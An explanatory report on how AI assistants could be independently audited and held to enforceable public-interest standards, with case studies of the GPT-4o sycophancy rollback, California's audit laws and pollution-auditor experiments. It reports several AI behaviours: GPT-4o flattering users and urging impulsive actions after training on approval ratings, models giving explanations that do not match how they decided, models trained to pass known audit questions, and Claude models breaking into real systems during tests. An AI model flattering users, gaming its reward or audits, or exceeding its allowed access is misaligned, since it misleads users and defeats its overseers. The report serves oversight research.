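# Independent oversight, enforceable ethics rules and public-interest standards for AI assistants: what they would require

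## Three demands made of AI companies, and the terms they use

An AI assistant is a generative AI product that answers people in conversation. OpenAI's ChatGPT is the best known; others include Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, about 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT in spring 2025. For the most part, the companies themselves decide what their assistants may say, test them, and choose when to release new versions. Critics ask for three things: outside bodies that can inspect assistants in use, ethics rules that carry consequences, and standards for assistants' answers that serve the public as well as the company.

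### What an assistant consists of

An AI assistant is built on a model, a very large neural network that has learned statistical patterns from an enormous body of text. The model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time by predicting what comes next, as staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explain in *SB 1119* (2026), an analysis of a bill on chatbots and children. The software normally chooses among the likely next tokens with some randomness, so the same question can produce different answers. An inspector can therefore learn from a screenshot of one bad answer that the assistant can go wrong, but almost nothing about how often it does.

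Companies turn a raw model into an assistant by training it further. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the process. Engineers first train the model on examples of ideal responses written by people or existing models. Then they have it answer prompts, score the answers with a set of "reward signals", and adjust the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it fits the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should act. The choice of signals and the weight given to each shape the assistant's behaviour.

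An assistant also has parts that the company can change without retraining the model. The system prompt contains standing instructions that the model receives before the user writes anything. Filters block certain requests or answers; xAI's Kids Mode for Grok, for example, uses them to keep out mature topics. Many assistants retain details from earlier chats and accept a user's own instructions on tone, so two people who type the same question may be using slightly different products. Companies also keep updating the models themselves. In about a year from May 2024, OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and each combined many small adjustments.

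Company staff make the decisions at each of these layers. Users can alter the tone through settings, and the law sets outer limits, which in the United States are mostly general. Fox Rothschild's *40 State AGs Warn Against Delusional LLM Outputs* (2025), a law firm's summary, lists duties to warn of risks, avoid marketing defective products, refrain from unfair or deceptive practices and safeguard children's privacy online. Individual states are passing more specific laws. In 2026 California became the third state, after Connecticut and Virginia, to enact a framework for independent audits of AI, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). While California's governor was still considering that year's bills, executives of the top AI companies met President Trump in Washington and endorsed a federal approach that favours self-regulation.

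### The demands, and why each needs the others

Independent oversight means scrutiny by a body that the company cannot appoint, pay, limit or silence at will. The body might be a regulator, an auditor, a university laboratory or a standing board. This demand covers who examines the company but not what they should look for.

OpenAI and other companies already publish ethics principles. A principle becomes an enforceable rule when a particular person or company must follow it, there is a test for whether they have broken it, somebody has the right to act if they have, and breaking it has consequences.

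Public-interest standards are requirements for what an assistant says or does, based on benefit to the public. Pleasing the user or the company is not enough to meet them. For example, an assistant could fail such a standard by telling a user that a poor business plan is brilliant, even if the user enjoys hearing it.

Holding a company to account requires a standard for what the assistant should do, evidence of what it actually does, a judge who compares the two, and a consequence when they differ. Public-interest standards provide the first, independent oversight provides the evidence and the judge, and enforceable rules set the consequence and who must bear it. Without a standard, an inspector with full access can report only what she personally objects to. A fine for harmful answers deters little if nobody outside the company can find out how common those answers are. A company can also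 publish a good standard and then release a product that breaches it, as OpenAI did in April 2025.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. Almost immediately, users complained that ChatGPT had started to flatter them absurdly. In one example from *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a user jokingly proposed opening a "soggy cereal cafe", and ChatGPT replied that the plan had "potential". Reporters interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the *New York Times* investigation. An assistant's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of truth or their own good is usually called sycophancy. OpenAI found that the model was also "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions, or reinforcing negative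 emotions".

OpenAI's Model Spec already explicitly discouraged sycophancy, but no test in the release process tracked it. The company's offline evaluations, which put a model through prepared sets of questions, covered mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. Its safety evaluations mostly covered direct harm by malicious users and answers on high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. In A/B tests, a small number of users tried the new version, and the company compared thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

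The results looked good, probably in part because of the fault itself. Among other changes, the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main signal that had been holding sycophancy in check. So the company trained the model partly on users' approval and then tested it partly by measuring their approval. A bigger A/B test of the same kind would most likely have given the same wrong answer with more confidence. Later research also suggests that user approval is an unreliable test. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cites a 2026 experiment by Cheng and colleagues, published in *Science*, in which a single conversation with a sycophantic assistant left people surer that they were right and less willing to repair a quarrel, yet users trusted such assistants more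 and wanted to keep using them.

OpenAI has experts try each new model before launch, which staff call a "vibe check", and some of them said that this one "felt" slightly off. Accounts differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI wrote that hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the Model Behavior team, which handles ChatGPT's tone, found the new version too eager to validate users and set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem. Nobody outside the company can tell which account is right without seeing the messages.

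OpenAI then had to weigh a few experts' unease against good numbers, and it launched the update, a decision it has since called "the wrong call". Those deciding also had a stake in the outcome. Nick Turley, who oversaw the update, ran ChatGPT as a product. By that April, the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important measure there, and the new version did well on it.

OpenAI's managers watched user feedback and internal signals for two days and decided on Sunday to withdraw the update. Staff changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the flattery, and on Monday they began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. The version they restored, from late March, was considered less sycophantic but still had some of the same problem. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying",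 and the restored version was one of those updates, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. OpenAI did not want to go back further and lose gains in mathematics, science and coding. In August, it introduced GPT-5, a less validating default model.

### What an outside body would have needed to stop it

An oversight body that started work when the complaints began could hardly have had the update rolled back sooner than OpenAI did. To prevent the launch, it would have needed advance notice, but OpenAI expected the update to be fairly subtle and did not announce it beforehand. It would also have needed enough time with the new version to compare its sycophancy with that of the version then in use, and access to the expert testers' comments, which were the only warning the company had. It would have needed a threshold for how much flattery must stop a launch, because a document that discourages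 flattery does not set one. Finally, it would have needed the authority to hold back a product that users in the trial preferred.

California has put all four parts in place for children through SB 1119, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 10 September 2026. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces the final text. The law covers "companion chatbots", a category that can include general assistants such as ChatGPT. From July 2027 a company that lets children use such a chatbot must assess the risks to them before it releases a new or substantially modified version. It must also take reasonable measures against "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context". Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one, and the state's Attorney General can ask a court for an injunction.

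If these provisions had applied in April 2025, they probably would not have prevented the launch, but they might have given prosecutors grounds to act afterward. After a company's initial audit, the law requires another every two years. It requires an extra audit before an update only if the change is substantial and the company's own risk assessment shows an increased risk to children. OpenAI thought the change was subtle and its evaluations looked fine, so it would have had no reason to call an auditor. At five major updates a year, a company would have a regular audit about once every ten updates. The risk assessment is more promising, because companies must describe their methods and justify relying on public benchmarks alone, which gives them a reason to build the kind of test that OpenAI lacked.

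Outside review might have achieved more with the March version, because that version drew less ridicule and OpenAI had commercial and technical reasons to keep it. A body with a standing right to test ChatGPT and order changes would have had months to do so.

### Who makes the demands, and what opponents fear

On 9 December 2025, 42 attorneys general, the chief legal officers of US states and territories, made all three demands in writing to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* lists the deaths they cited, including the suicides of a 14-year-old in Florida and a 16-year-old in California. The attorneys general classed sycophantic and delusional outputs as "dark patterns", a legal term for designs that undermine a user's ability to choose freely, and described the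 harm in nearly the same words as OpenAI's post-mortem.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reprints the 16 safeguards that the attorneys general requested. They asked companies to write policies on sycophancy, test for it before release, and recall products if they cannot stem dangerous outputs. They wanted outside auditors to examine the models and regulators to be able to review the audits. Academics and civil-society groups should be free to evaluate systems before release and to publish their findings without the company's approval. The attorneys general also wanted named executives to be responsible for safety, and safety decisions to be kept separate from the pursuit of revenue, which OpenAI did not do in its April launch.

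The attorneys general asked for commitments by 16 January 2026. Gizmodo's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Others Receive Warning Letter from Dozens of State Attorneys General* points out that such joint letters have no legal force, though they put companies on notice and can strengthen a later lawsuit. The attorneys general of California and Texas did not sign. OpenAI said it "shares their concerns", while Microsoft, Google and Meta declined to comment, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses*.

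Consumer groups focus mainly on consequences for companies. In early 2026, the privacy organisation EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay published a model bill that treats chatbots as products and makes companies liable for injuries, as the maker of a charger that starts a fire would be. More than 70 organisations have endorsed the bill. Those calling for an independent judge include a founding member of Meta's Oversight Board, the body that reviews the company's decisions on users' posts. This member's article in Just Security, *AI Needs Accountability. We Can’t Rely on Companies and Governments Alone*, argues for an overseer of AI that makes binding decisions, chooses its own members and can act before harm occurs.

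Some company leaders have also accepted outside audits, at least on terms they helped to draft. Early in 2026, OpenAI and the children's group Common Sense Media proposed a California ballot measure on chatbots that included audits and risk assessments. Child-safety and civil-society groups attacked it in an open letter titled "Oppose OpenAI Writing Its Own Regulations in California", and the sponsors halted the effort. The groups objected to capture, in which established companies bend rules to suit themselves. Smaller firms also have reason to worry about capture, because rules that burden them disproportionately leave the largest companies better placed. American Innovators Network, which represents startups, told the committee that yearly risk assessments and audits would cost its members disproportionately.

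Larger companies object to the cost as well. TechNet, a technology trade group, argued that mandatory audits are expensive, expose trade secrets, and do not necessarily make products safer than strong internal evaluation. The GPT-4o case weakens the last claim, because OpenAI's internal evaluation was extensive and still missed the fault. Delay is a more serious objection than it may seem, because holding back an update also holds back its improvements, and the March version had real ones. California's legislators made concessions on cost. The June 2026 draft of SB 1119 required yearly audits and sent every report to the Attorney General. The final law requires audits every two years, sends the Attorney General a summary unless there is cause to ask for more, and exempts companies with revenue under $500 million until 2032.

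The fear of censorship concerns the standard itself. The June draft told companies to prevent "excessively sycophantic" responses to children, and defined sycophancy by whether its purpose or effect was to keep users engaged. American Innovators Network said this was too vague to comply with, invited censorship and might breach the First Amendment, the US constitutional guarantee of free speech. The final wording about disproportionate praise is easier to apply because an auditor can judge it from a transcript without investigating anyone's motives, but someone must still decide what is disproportionate. Some supporters of oversight do not want the state to make that decision. The Oversight Board member writing in Just Security wants any overseer of AI to be independent of governments too, and cites Gabon, where the authorities suspended Facebook and TikTok on grounds that included false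 information and cyberbullying.

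## What makes an overseer independent

An overseer can be free of a company in one respect and depend on it in another. An auditor who owns no OpenAI shares may still need OpenAI to hire her again next year. A university laboratory that takes none of the company's money can lose its access after publishing an unwelcome result. Judging an overseer's independence therefore requires asking who selects it, who pays it, who decides what it examines, who may publish its findings, who can dismiss it, and whether staff move between it and the company.

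A single dependence on the company can undermine an overseer who is otherwise independent. Suppose that in April 2025 OpenAI had asked an auditor with no financial ties to the company to check how well it ran its safety evaluations. She would probably have approved them and missed the model's flattery of users, because none of them measured it. An auditor who can choose what to examine may still go easy on a company if she hopes to work there.

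### Five arrangements compared

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) grades auditors from 0 to 3 by who controls them. A company reviewing itself scores 0, a second team in the same reporting line scores 1, and a separate organisation that the company pays scores 2. An auditor scores 3 if someone other than the company appoints and pays it and it has enforceable rights of access. The bottom row of the table applies this scale to five arrangements.

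| | Internal team | Contractor paid by the company | Assessor assigned by a third party | Government body | Uninvited outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects it? | Company | Company | Third party | Government | The outsider |
| Who pays? | Company | Company | Central pool, or company at a fixed price | Taxpayers or fee-payers | University, donors or publisher |
| Who sets the scope? | Company | Company, by contract | Third party or written rules | Law and the agency | The outsider, within the limits of access |
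| Who may publish? | Company | Whoever the contract allows | Whoever the rules allow | Agency, within secrecy laws | The outsider |
| Who can dismiss it? | Company | Company, by not rehiring | Third party | Government | Nobody, but the company can close accounts |
| Do staff move across? | They already work there | Yes, unless rules forbid it | Yes, unless rules forbid it | Yes, unless rules forbid it | Yes |
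| Grade | 0 or 1 | 2 | 3 if the company does not pay | 3 if it can compel access | Free of control, but no right of access |

Internal teams know the most about a company's models but have the least power over its decisions. According to employees, OpenAI's managers launched the April update despite the Model Behavior team's doubts. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for audits of the leading AI developers, does not count such teams as independent, even when they operate apart from the product staff.

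Most outside testing that uses a developer's confidential information is done under privately negotiated contracts, some of which keep even the tester's name secret. Developers take part by choice, so a tester who wants access to the next model has a reason to stay on good terms with the developer. This pressure applies even to testers funded by philanthropy, so a rule about fees does not remove it.

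Outsiders who test a system uninvited can publish what they like. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported racial disparities in COMPAS, software that predicts whether offenders will commit another crime, which led to a re-evaluation of the software's use. In 2020 Twitter users noticed that the site's photo-cropping tool favoured white faces, which Twitter later confirmed. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of an auditing bill, cites both cases as successes but adds that outsiders find testing hard when they can see only what customers see.

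Auditors can also lose independence by using AI. An auditor who has a model grade thousands of answers for flattery may pick one from the same family as the product, and that model may rate the same flattery highly. Ghanem and Al-Bander use a formula from survey sampling to show how much shared errors reduce the value of extra auditors. If the errors of *n* auditors have a correlation of ρ, together they are worth *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent auditors. At a correlation of 0.5, ten auditors are worth about 1.8 independent ones, and no number of them is worth more than two. Buying models from several vendors helps less than one might hope. In a study that Ghanem and Al-Bander cite, nine AI judges from seven model families were worth roughly two independent votes.

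### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The main experimental evidence on how selection and payment affect auditors comes from factories. Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly report from an outside auditor. Until a reform in 2015, the plants chose and paid these auditors. As safeguards, the rules required the regulator to recertify audit teams every two years and barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row. A firm that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certification.

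Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that the safeguards had largely failed. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, when the work at a typical textile plant should have cost around 40,000. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the samples. Their readings tended to cluster just below the legal limit, where they would attract little attention.

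Working with the regulator, the researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat to a new system. They chose an auditor at random for each of these plants and paid the auditor 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within about ten days. In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy, as measured by these back-checks. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

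Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the limit. The new system cut that share by 23 percentage points, or 80%. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and these firms reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come from attracting more honest firms.

The plants responded by cutting their average emissions by 0.21 standard deviations. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from J-PAL, the research network behind the trial, puts the drop at 28%. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. They faced the greatest risk from an honest report, because the regulator kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for readings far above the limit.

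The trial does not prove that companies should not pay their auditors, although people sometimes cite it for that. Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package and could not measure the effect of each part. They argue that each part depends on the others. Without random assignment, a reputation for leniency would still win an auditor business. Without back-checks, a plant could pay its auditor on the side, and without an adequate fixed fee the auditor might not do the work at all. When Gujarat extended the reform across the state in 2015, plants still paid for their audits, but the price was fixed and software assigned the auditors at random, so the plants could no longer use their money to bargain.

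### What carries over to AI

Auditors of AI companies would face almost the same incentive. If a company can choose its auditor, each auditor gains from a reputation for being reasonable, which can easily come to mean lenient. Gujarat's old scheme also shows that certification, rotation and the threat of expulsion may achieve little while the client still chooses the auditor.

The biggest difference between auditing factories and auditing AI assistants is measurement. A factory's emissions have a unit and a legal limit, and a second inspector can check the first with the same instrument. There is no agreed unit or legal limit for flattery, so two honest auditors could disagree about the same assistant. Back-checking would be easier for AI in one way, because a second team could run the same prompts on a stored copy of the same version without visiting anyone. The company would have to keep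 that copy, and both teams would have to run each prompt often enough to average out the randomness in the answers.

Random assignment also requires enough auditors to choose from. In the first year of the trial, Gujarat had 42 audit firms for a few hundred plants. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people in the world work full-time on safety evaluation of the most advanced AI, concentrated in a handful of organisations. Two of the best known, METR and Apollo Research, have at most about 70 staff between them. Many experts in the field hold shares in the companies they would audit. An AI company can also offer an auditor far more than a small textile plant could, including a well-paid job and early access to its models.

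Finally, Gujarat's plants cleaned up because a truthful report could lead to a penalty. The same audit would probably have done much less if the regulator had only filed the report.

### California's two auditing laws

On 9 September 2026 Governor Newsom signed two bills on who may audit AI. An AI company's duty to have an audit comes from other statutes, such as California's SB 1119 on children's chatbots or a law Illinois passed in 2026 for the largest developers.

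AB 1405 regulates the auditors. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) reproduces the final text, which requires the state's Government Operations Agency to open a public registry by January 2029. From then on, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. Such an audit examines the controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. Audits that other statutes require before the registry opens do not have to wait for it.

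Registered auditors must refuse work if they have a financial, business or employment interest that could reasonably be expected to impair their judgment, although a reasonable audit fee does not count. They may not audit systems they helped to design or run. They may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, held a job at the company with material responsibility for the matter under audit. Nobody may seek or accept a job with the company while working on its audit. An earlier draft would have barred auditors from joining the company for 12 months afterwards, but legislators dropped that rule, so auditors can start negotiating for a job there as soon as the audit ends.

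The auditor must sign the report and list any material gaps in the evidence or access available. This list helps a reader tell whether the audit found no problems or was too limited to find them. But the auditor delivers the report to the company, and AB 1405 does not require anyone to publish it. Members of the public, including the auditor's own employees, can report misconduct to the agency, which may investigate, remove the auditor from the registry and refer the case to the Attorney General. Licensed accountants can satisfy most of these rules by following their profession's standards, and the state's accountancy board investigates complaints against them.

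SB 813 also requires the same agency to set criteria, by January 2028, for designating some auditors as "independent verification organizations", or IVOs, which have shown expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. The final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) is explicit that no developer has to hire one. An IVO may charge the company it assesses market rates, but the fee cannot depend on the result. Each year it must report to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on any changes to its funding that bear on its independence, but it does not have to tell them what it found at any particular company.

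Hiring an IVO brings a company little legal benefit. If someone sues the company over harm from its AI, an audit that follows the state's standards is relevant evidence but does not settle the case. The first version of the bill offered much more. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a court would have presumed that a developer took reasonable care if an approved private body had certified its system, unless the injured person could prove otherwise. That would have given companies a strong reason both to seek certification and to choose the most lenient certifier. A later draft replaced the presumption with a state commission on AI safety standards, and the final law has neither.

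### Where stronger proposals go further

California's laws resemble Gujarat's scheme before the experiment. The state certifies auditors, forbids obvious conflicts of interest and can expel offenders, while the company still chooses its auditor and negotiates the fee. Banning fees that depend on the result removes the crudest form of influence, but an auditor can still guess which kind of report will get her hired again.

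Brundage and colleagues make the same point and propose further safeguards. Auditing firms should avoid relying on one client for much of their income. Other professions often set the limit at 10% or 15% of annual fees, though Brundage and colleagues concede that AI may need a higher one because there are so few clients. Lead auditors should own no shares in the company they audit. People moving between the auditor and the company, in either direction, should face a waiting period, during which recent employees of the company could still do narrow technical work as subcontractors. Standard contracts would make it harder for companies to shop for a lenient auditor, and auditors would choose their own tests instead of confirming the company's.

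They also want someone to audit the auditors. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the work of firms that audit listed companies. The United States created it after the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron. An AI version could have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access, much like Gujarat's back-checks. California's agency, by contrast, may investigate when someone complains, but AB 1405 does not require it to re-examine audits at random.

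Brundage and colleagues list insurers, industry levies and pools run by regulators as possible sources of payment, but do not choose among them because there is so little evidence. They wanted progress by the end of 2026. In a June 2026 policy framework that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes, Anthropic called for government or pooled funding of evaluators, who would be free to publish their criticisms as long as they protected confidential information. Pooled funding would do little good, though, if each developer could still pick its own evaluator from the pool's list, and the quoted passages leave open whether it could.

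### Meta's Oversight Board

The best-known attempt by a technology company to bind itself is Meta's Oversight Board. AFP's *Zuckerberg* (2019) reported the promise, made at its founding, that the Board's content decisions would bind even the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. The title of Board member Nossel's essay on AI oversight, *Tying Tech to the Mast* (2026), refers to the same kind of self-restraint. Ulysses had his crew tie him up before he heard the Sirens because he knew he would not want to be tied once he heard them.

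Meta's Oversight Board has some good safeguards for its independence. Meta finances the Board through a trust, to which it irrevocably committed $130 million in 2019 and another $150 million in 2022, so it cannot take back money already given because it dislikes a ruling. Under the charter, Meta chose the first co-chairs and helped them choose the first members, but the Board has since taken the lead in filling its own seats. The trustees can remove members for misconduct but not for how they decide cases. The Board also publishes its decisions. Its independence is less secure in the long run, because the trust will eventually need more money and only Meta has an obvious reason to provide it.

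Scope is a bigger limitation. The Board can order Meta to restore or remove a particular post, but it can only recommend changes to the company's policies. In 2021 it upheld Facebook's suspension of Donald Trump but rejected the open-ended penalty, and Facebook then set a two-year term. That ruling constrained a decision of great public importance. But in January 2025 Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosened its rules on hateful conduct without first putting the changes to the Board, which criticised their haste in later rulings.

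In two disputes from 2026, the Board looked beyond individual posts. In June it found that a ban raised "serious questions" about due process in how Meta deactivates accounts, according to MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process* (2026). In October the co-chairs of the Oversight Board (2026) issued a statement on Meta's handling of the Instagram account of "No Kings", a protest movement against President Trump, and of elections in Brazil and elsewhere. According to Combs (2026), in *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement*, Meta blamed technical glitches for the removal of content, while critics alleged suppression. A power to restore posts cannot settle that dispute, which would require someone to examine the systems that removed the content.

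This problem would be worse with an AI assistant. A post stays the same while a panel deliberates, and restoring it gives the user back what was lost. An assistant's answer is one of many it could have given, usually in a private conversation, and a ruling that it was too flattering would not change the next one. A board for assistants would need binding power over what shapes many answers at once, such as the behaviour specification, the system prompt and the decision to release a new version. Meta kept the equivalent powers over its platforms for itself.

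### Independence from the state

A government agency avoids most of these weaknesses. The company cannot choose it, control its funding or dismiss it, and legislators can give it the power to demand records and block a product. Some agencies are also well staffed. Brundage and colleagues report that Britain's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical employees and £66 million a year, which makes it larger than the main private testers. In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for regulation modelled on the US Federal Aviation Administration, with outside testing of the most powerful models and the power to block or reverse the release of any that fail.

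That same month the US government did reverse a release, when the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models on 12 June. It used export controls, which normally keep sensitive technology out of foreign hands. The models returned on 1 July. An executive order that June had called for a "voluntary framework" giving the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and had disclaimed any licensing requirement. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, concluded that the United States now had a licensing system in practice.

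The episode shows that a state can stop an AI company. In under three weeks the government showed more power over a released product than Meta's Board has ever had. But the overseer was accountable to almost nobody outside the administration. According to The Information, the administration was still refusing in early November to release information on the testing framework. Without published criteria and findings, outsiders cannot tell whether officials averted a danger, made a mistake or punished a company they disliked. Other developers have to guess how to stay out of trouble, and they may conclude that they need to please the president.

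That last possibility is especially serious for assistants, because they answer questions about the government itself. If an agency can withdraw a product without disclosing its reasons, a company may soften its assistant's answers without being ordered to. Government overseers also struggle to match the industry's salaries, and their priorities can change with an election.

The case for involving the state remains strong, since only the state can compel a company to open its records and punish it for refusing. The disagreement is over how much more power to give it. Brundage and colleagues would let governments approve the final standards and leave inspections to a non-profit body that can pay competitive salaries. Several governments would appoint and remove the body's board members, and its funding would come from varied sources, to guard against capture by any one government. People from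 outside both the AI and auditing industries would hold a significant share of the board seats. Rival governments may not agree on such a board, and the shortage of specialists would limit the body as much as any other overseer.

The June 2026 draft of California's SB 813 proposed a similar commission of seven members, five of them appointed by the governor. Encode, an advocacy group, objected that this would give one branch of government too much influence, and the bill's author agreed to give each house of the legislature an appointment. The California Chamber of Commerce doubted that any seven people could know enough to set standards for everything from hospitals to power grids. Legislators later dropped the commission and gave the job of designating IVOs to the Government Operations Agency, which answers to the governor alone.

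SB 813 does at least require the agency to publish its criteria. Under AB 1405, before removing an auditor from the registry, the agency must give the auditor written reasons and a reasonable opportunity to fix the problem or contest the decision. A similar rule for withdrawing AI models could let emergency orders take effect at once and require the reasons soon afterwards. The government could then still act quickly, and a court would be able to review its reasons.

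## What an auditor must be able to see

Independence protects an auditor's judgment, but the auditor also needs evidence. In early 2024, outside testers of the leading AI models mostly had black-box access, meaning they could send a model questions and read its answers. Grey-box access adds some of the model's internal workings, and white-box access opens all of them. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need white-box access, as well as "outside-the-box" access to the company's records of how it built, tested and released the system. Companies had argued for less access than this. While lobbying the European Union over its AI Act in 2021, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than direct access to source code, and gave input/output auditing as an example.

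*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors should always be able to do at least black-box testing, because it produces concrete evidence about the system being audited and because AI systems are easy to question repeatedly. How much more access an auditor needs depends on the claim she wants to check.

### What each kind of access can settle

An auditor can use black-box queries to prove that an assistant is capable of giving a bad answer. With enough prompts, she can also estimate how often it gives such answers to similar questions, and whether a new version flatters people more than the old one did. Her results describe what users get as long as she tests the product they use, since the version that companies offer to software developers may lack the consumer app's system prompt and memory.

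An auditor cannot learn from an assistant's answers alone why it gave them. Asking the assistant helps little because, as Casper and colleagues point out, language models' explanations of their decisions tend not to match the process that produced those decisions. A company that knows the auditor's questions in advance can also train the model to answer them acceptably without fixing the underlying fault.

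Model internals consist mainly of weights, the numbers a model learned in training, and activations, the values it computes while processing a conversation. Casper and colleagues illustrate their use with political sycophancy. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether an assistant changes its answers when users mention that they are conservative or liberal. With black-box access, she can only collect examples and look for pandering. White-box access also lets her train a simple classifier to predict the user's politics from the model's activations. If the classifier fails, the model has probably not kept the information and so cannot tailor its answers to it.

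That would be strong evidence, but an auditor will rarely get a result so clear. There are good reasons for a capable model to keep track of what a user has said about himself, so a classifier that detects his politics does not prove that the model panders to them. Partial access can still save a lot of work. An auditor who can see the probability that the model assigns to each possible next token can calculate the chance of a particular sentence directly, without generating thousands of answers and counting how often it appears. An auditor cannot learn from a model's internals how users react to an answer or what the company wanted.

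An auditor can tell from the system prompt whether the company gave the model a particular instruction, such as to avoid criticising the company's owner, but not whether the model obeys it. A company can produce the same behaviour through training, without any written instruction. The auditor also needs a dated history of the prompt, because a company can change it within hours, as OpenAI did in April 2025.

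Filters matter because a black-box tester cannot tell a well-behaved model from a badly behaved one with a filter in front of it. An auditor who can switch the filter off may find that the model gives dangerous medical advice and that only the filter blocks it. Users who phrase the question unusually might then get the advice despite the filter.

Training and test records show what the company rewarded and what it checked. An auditor with OpenAI's records could have seen, before testing GPT-4o, that the company had added a reward for thumbs-up ratings and had no test for sycophancy. She could then have written the test herself. But records do not reliably predict behaviour, since OpenAI had all of them and still did not foresee that GPT-4o would flatter users.

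Sometimes the records an auditor needs do not exist. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) says that many AI developers regard documentation as optional and too slow for the pace of their work. The EU's AI Act requires technical documentation and system logs, but mainly for high-risk uses such as hiring, education and policing, which do not include ordinary conversation with an assistant.

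Logs of real conversations are the best evidence of how often something has happened, to which users and after how many messages. They come too late to prevent a bad launch, although a company can replay old conversations with a new version of the assistant to see how its answers differ. Logs also end when the user closes the app, so they seldom show whether the user followed the advice.

Searching logs is difficult. Nobody can read a billion conversations, so an auditor needs software to flag the suspicious ones. If one conversation in 100,000 contains a serious failure and the software wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, the auditor will get about 1,000 false alarms for each real case.

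Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search on this scale through records of tests and training, not users' chats. The company was looking for cases in which its Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. A first scan of about 141,000 transcripts led it to three incidents but missed a set of relevant records. Staff noticed that set in August 2026 because they were gathering transcripts for METR, the outside evaluator, to examine. It contained evidence of a fourth incident, which Anthropic had held since January. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts, and found no further incidents as serious.

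An auditor can use the minutes of release decisions, and the related messages and checklists, to establish what managers knew and who overruled whom. Testing GPT-4o could not resolve the dispute over what OpenAI's testers said before the April launch. But minutes cannot show whether an answer was harmful. Staff may also write less down if they expect an auditor to read it, which is one reason to interview them as well.

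### How many tests it takes to find a rare failure

Suppose an assistant fails in a fraction *p* of conversations. The chance that one test conversation goes well is 1 − *p*, so the chance that *n* independent tests all go well is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. An auditor who has seen no failures wants to know how large *p* could still be. By the usual convention, she takes the value at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

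(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very nearly −*p*. The upper limit on the failure rate, with 95% confidence, is therefore about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

If an auditor runs 1,000 tests without a failure, she can say with 95% confidence that the assistant fails in no more than about 0.3% of conversations. Over a billion conversations, that rate would allow up to about three million failures.

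By the same formula, if a failure occurs once in 100,000 conversations, the auditor needs about 300,000 tests for a 95% chance of seeing it even once. A billion real conversations would contain about 10,000 such failures, and ChatGPT's users in spring 2025 would have reached a billion in two weeks if each held only one conversation a week. Measuring a change in the failure rate takes far more tests than finding one example. To have a good chance of showing that an update had doubled this rate, the auditor would need roughly two million tests of each version.

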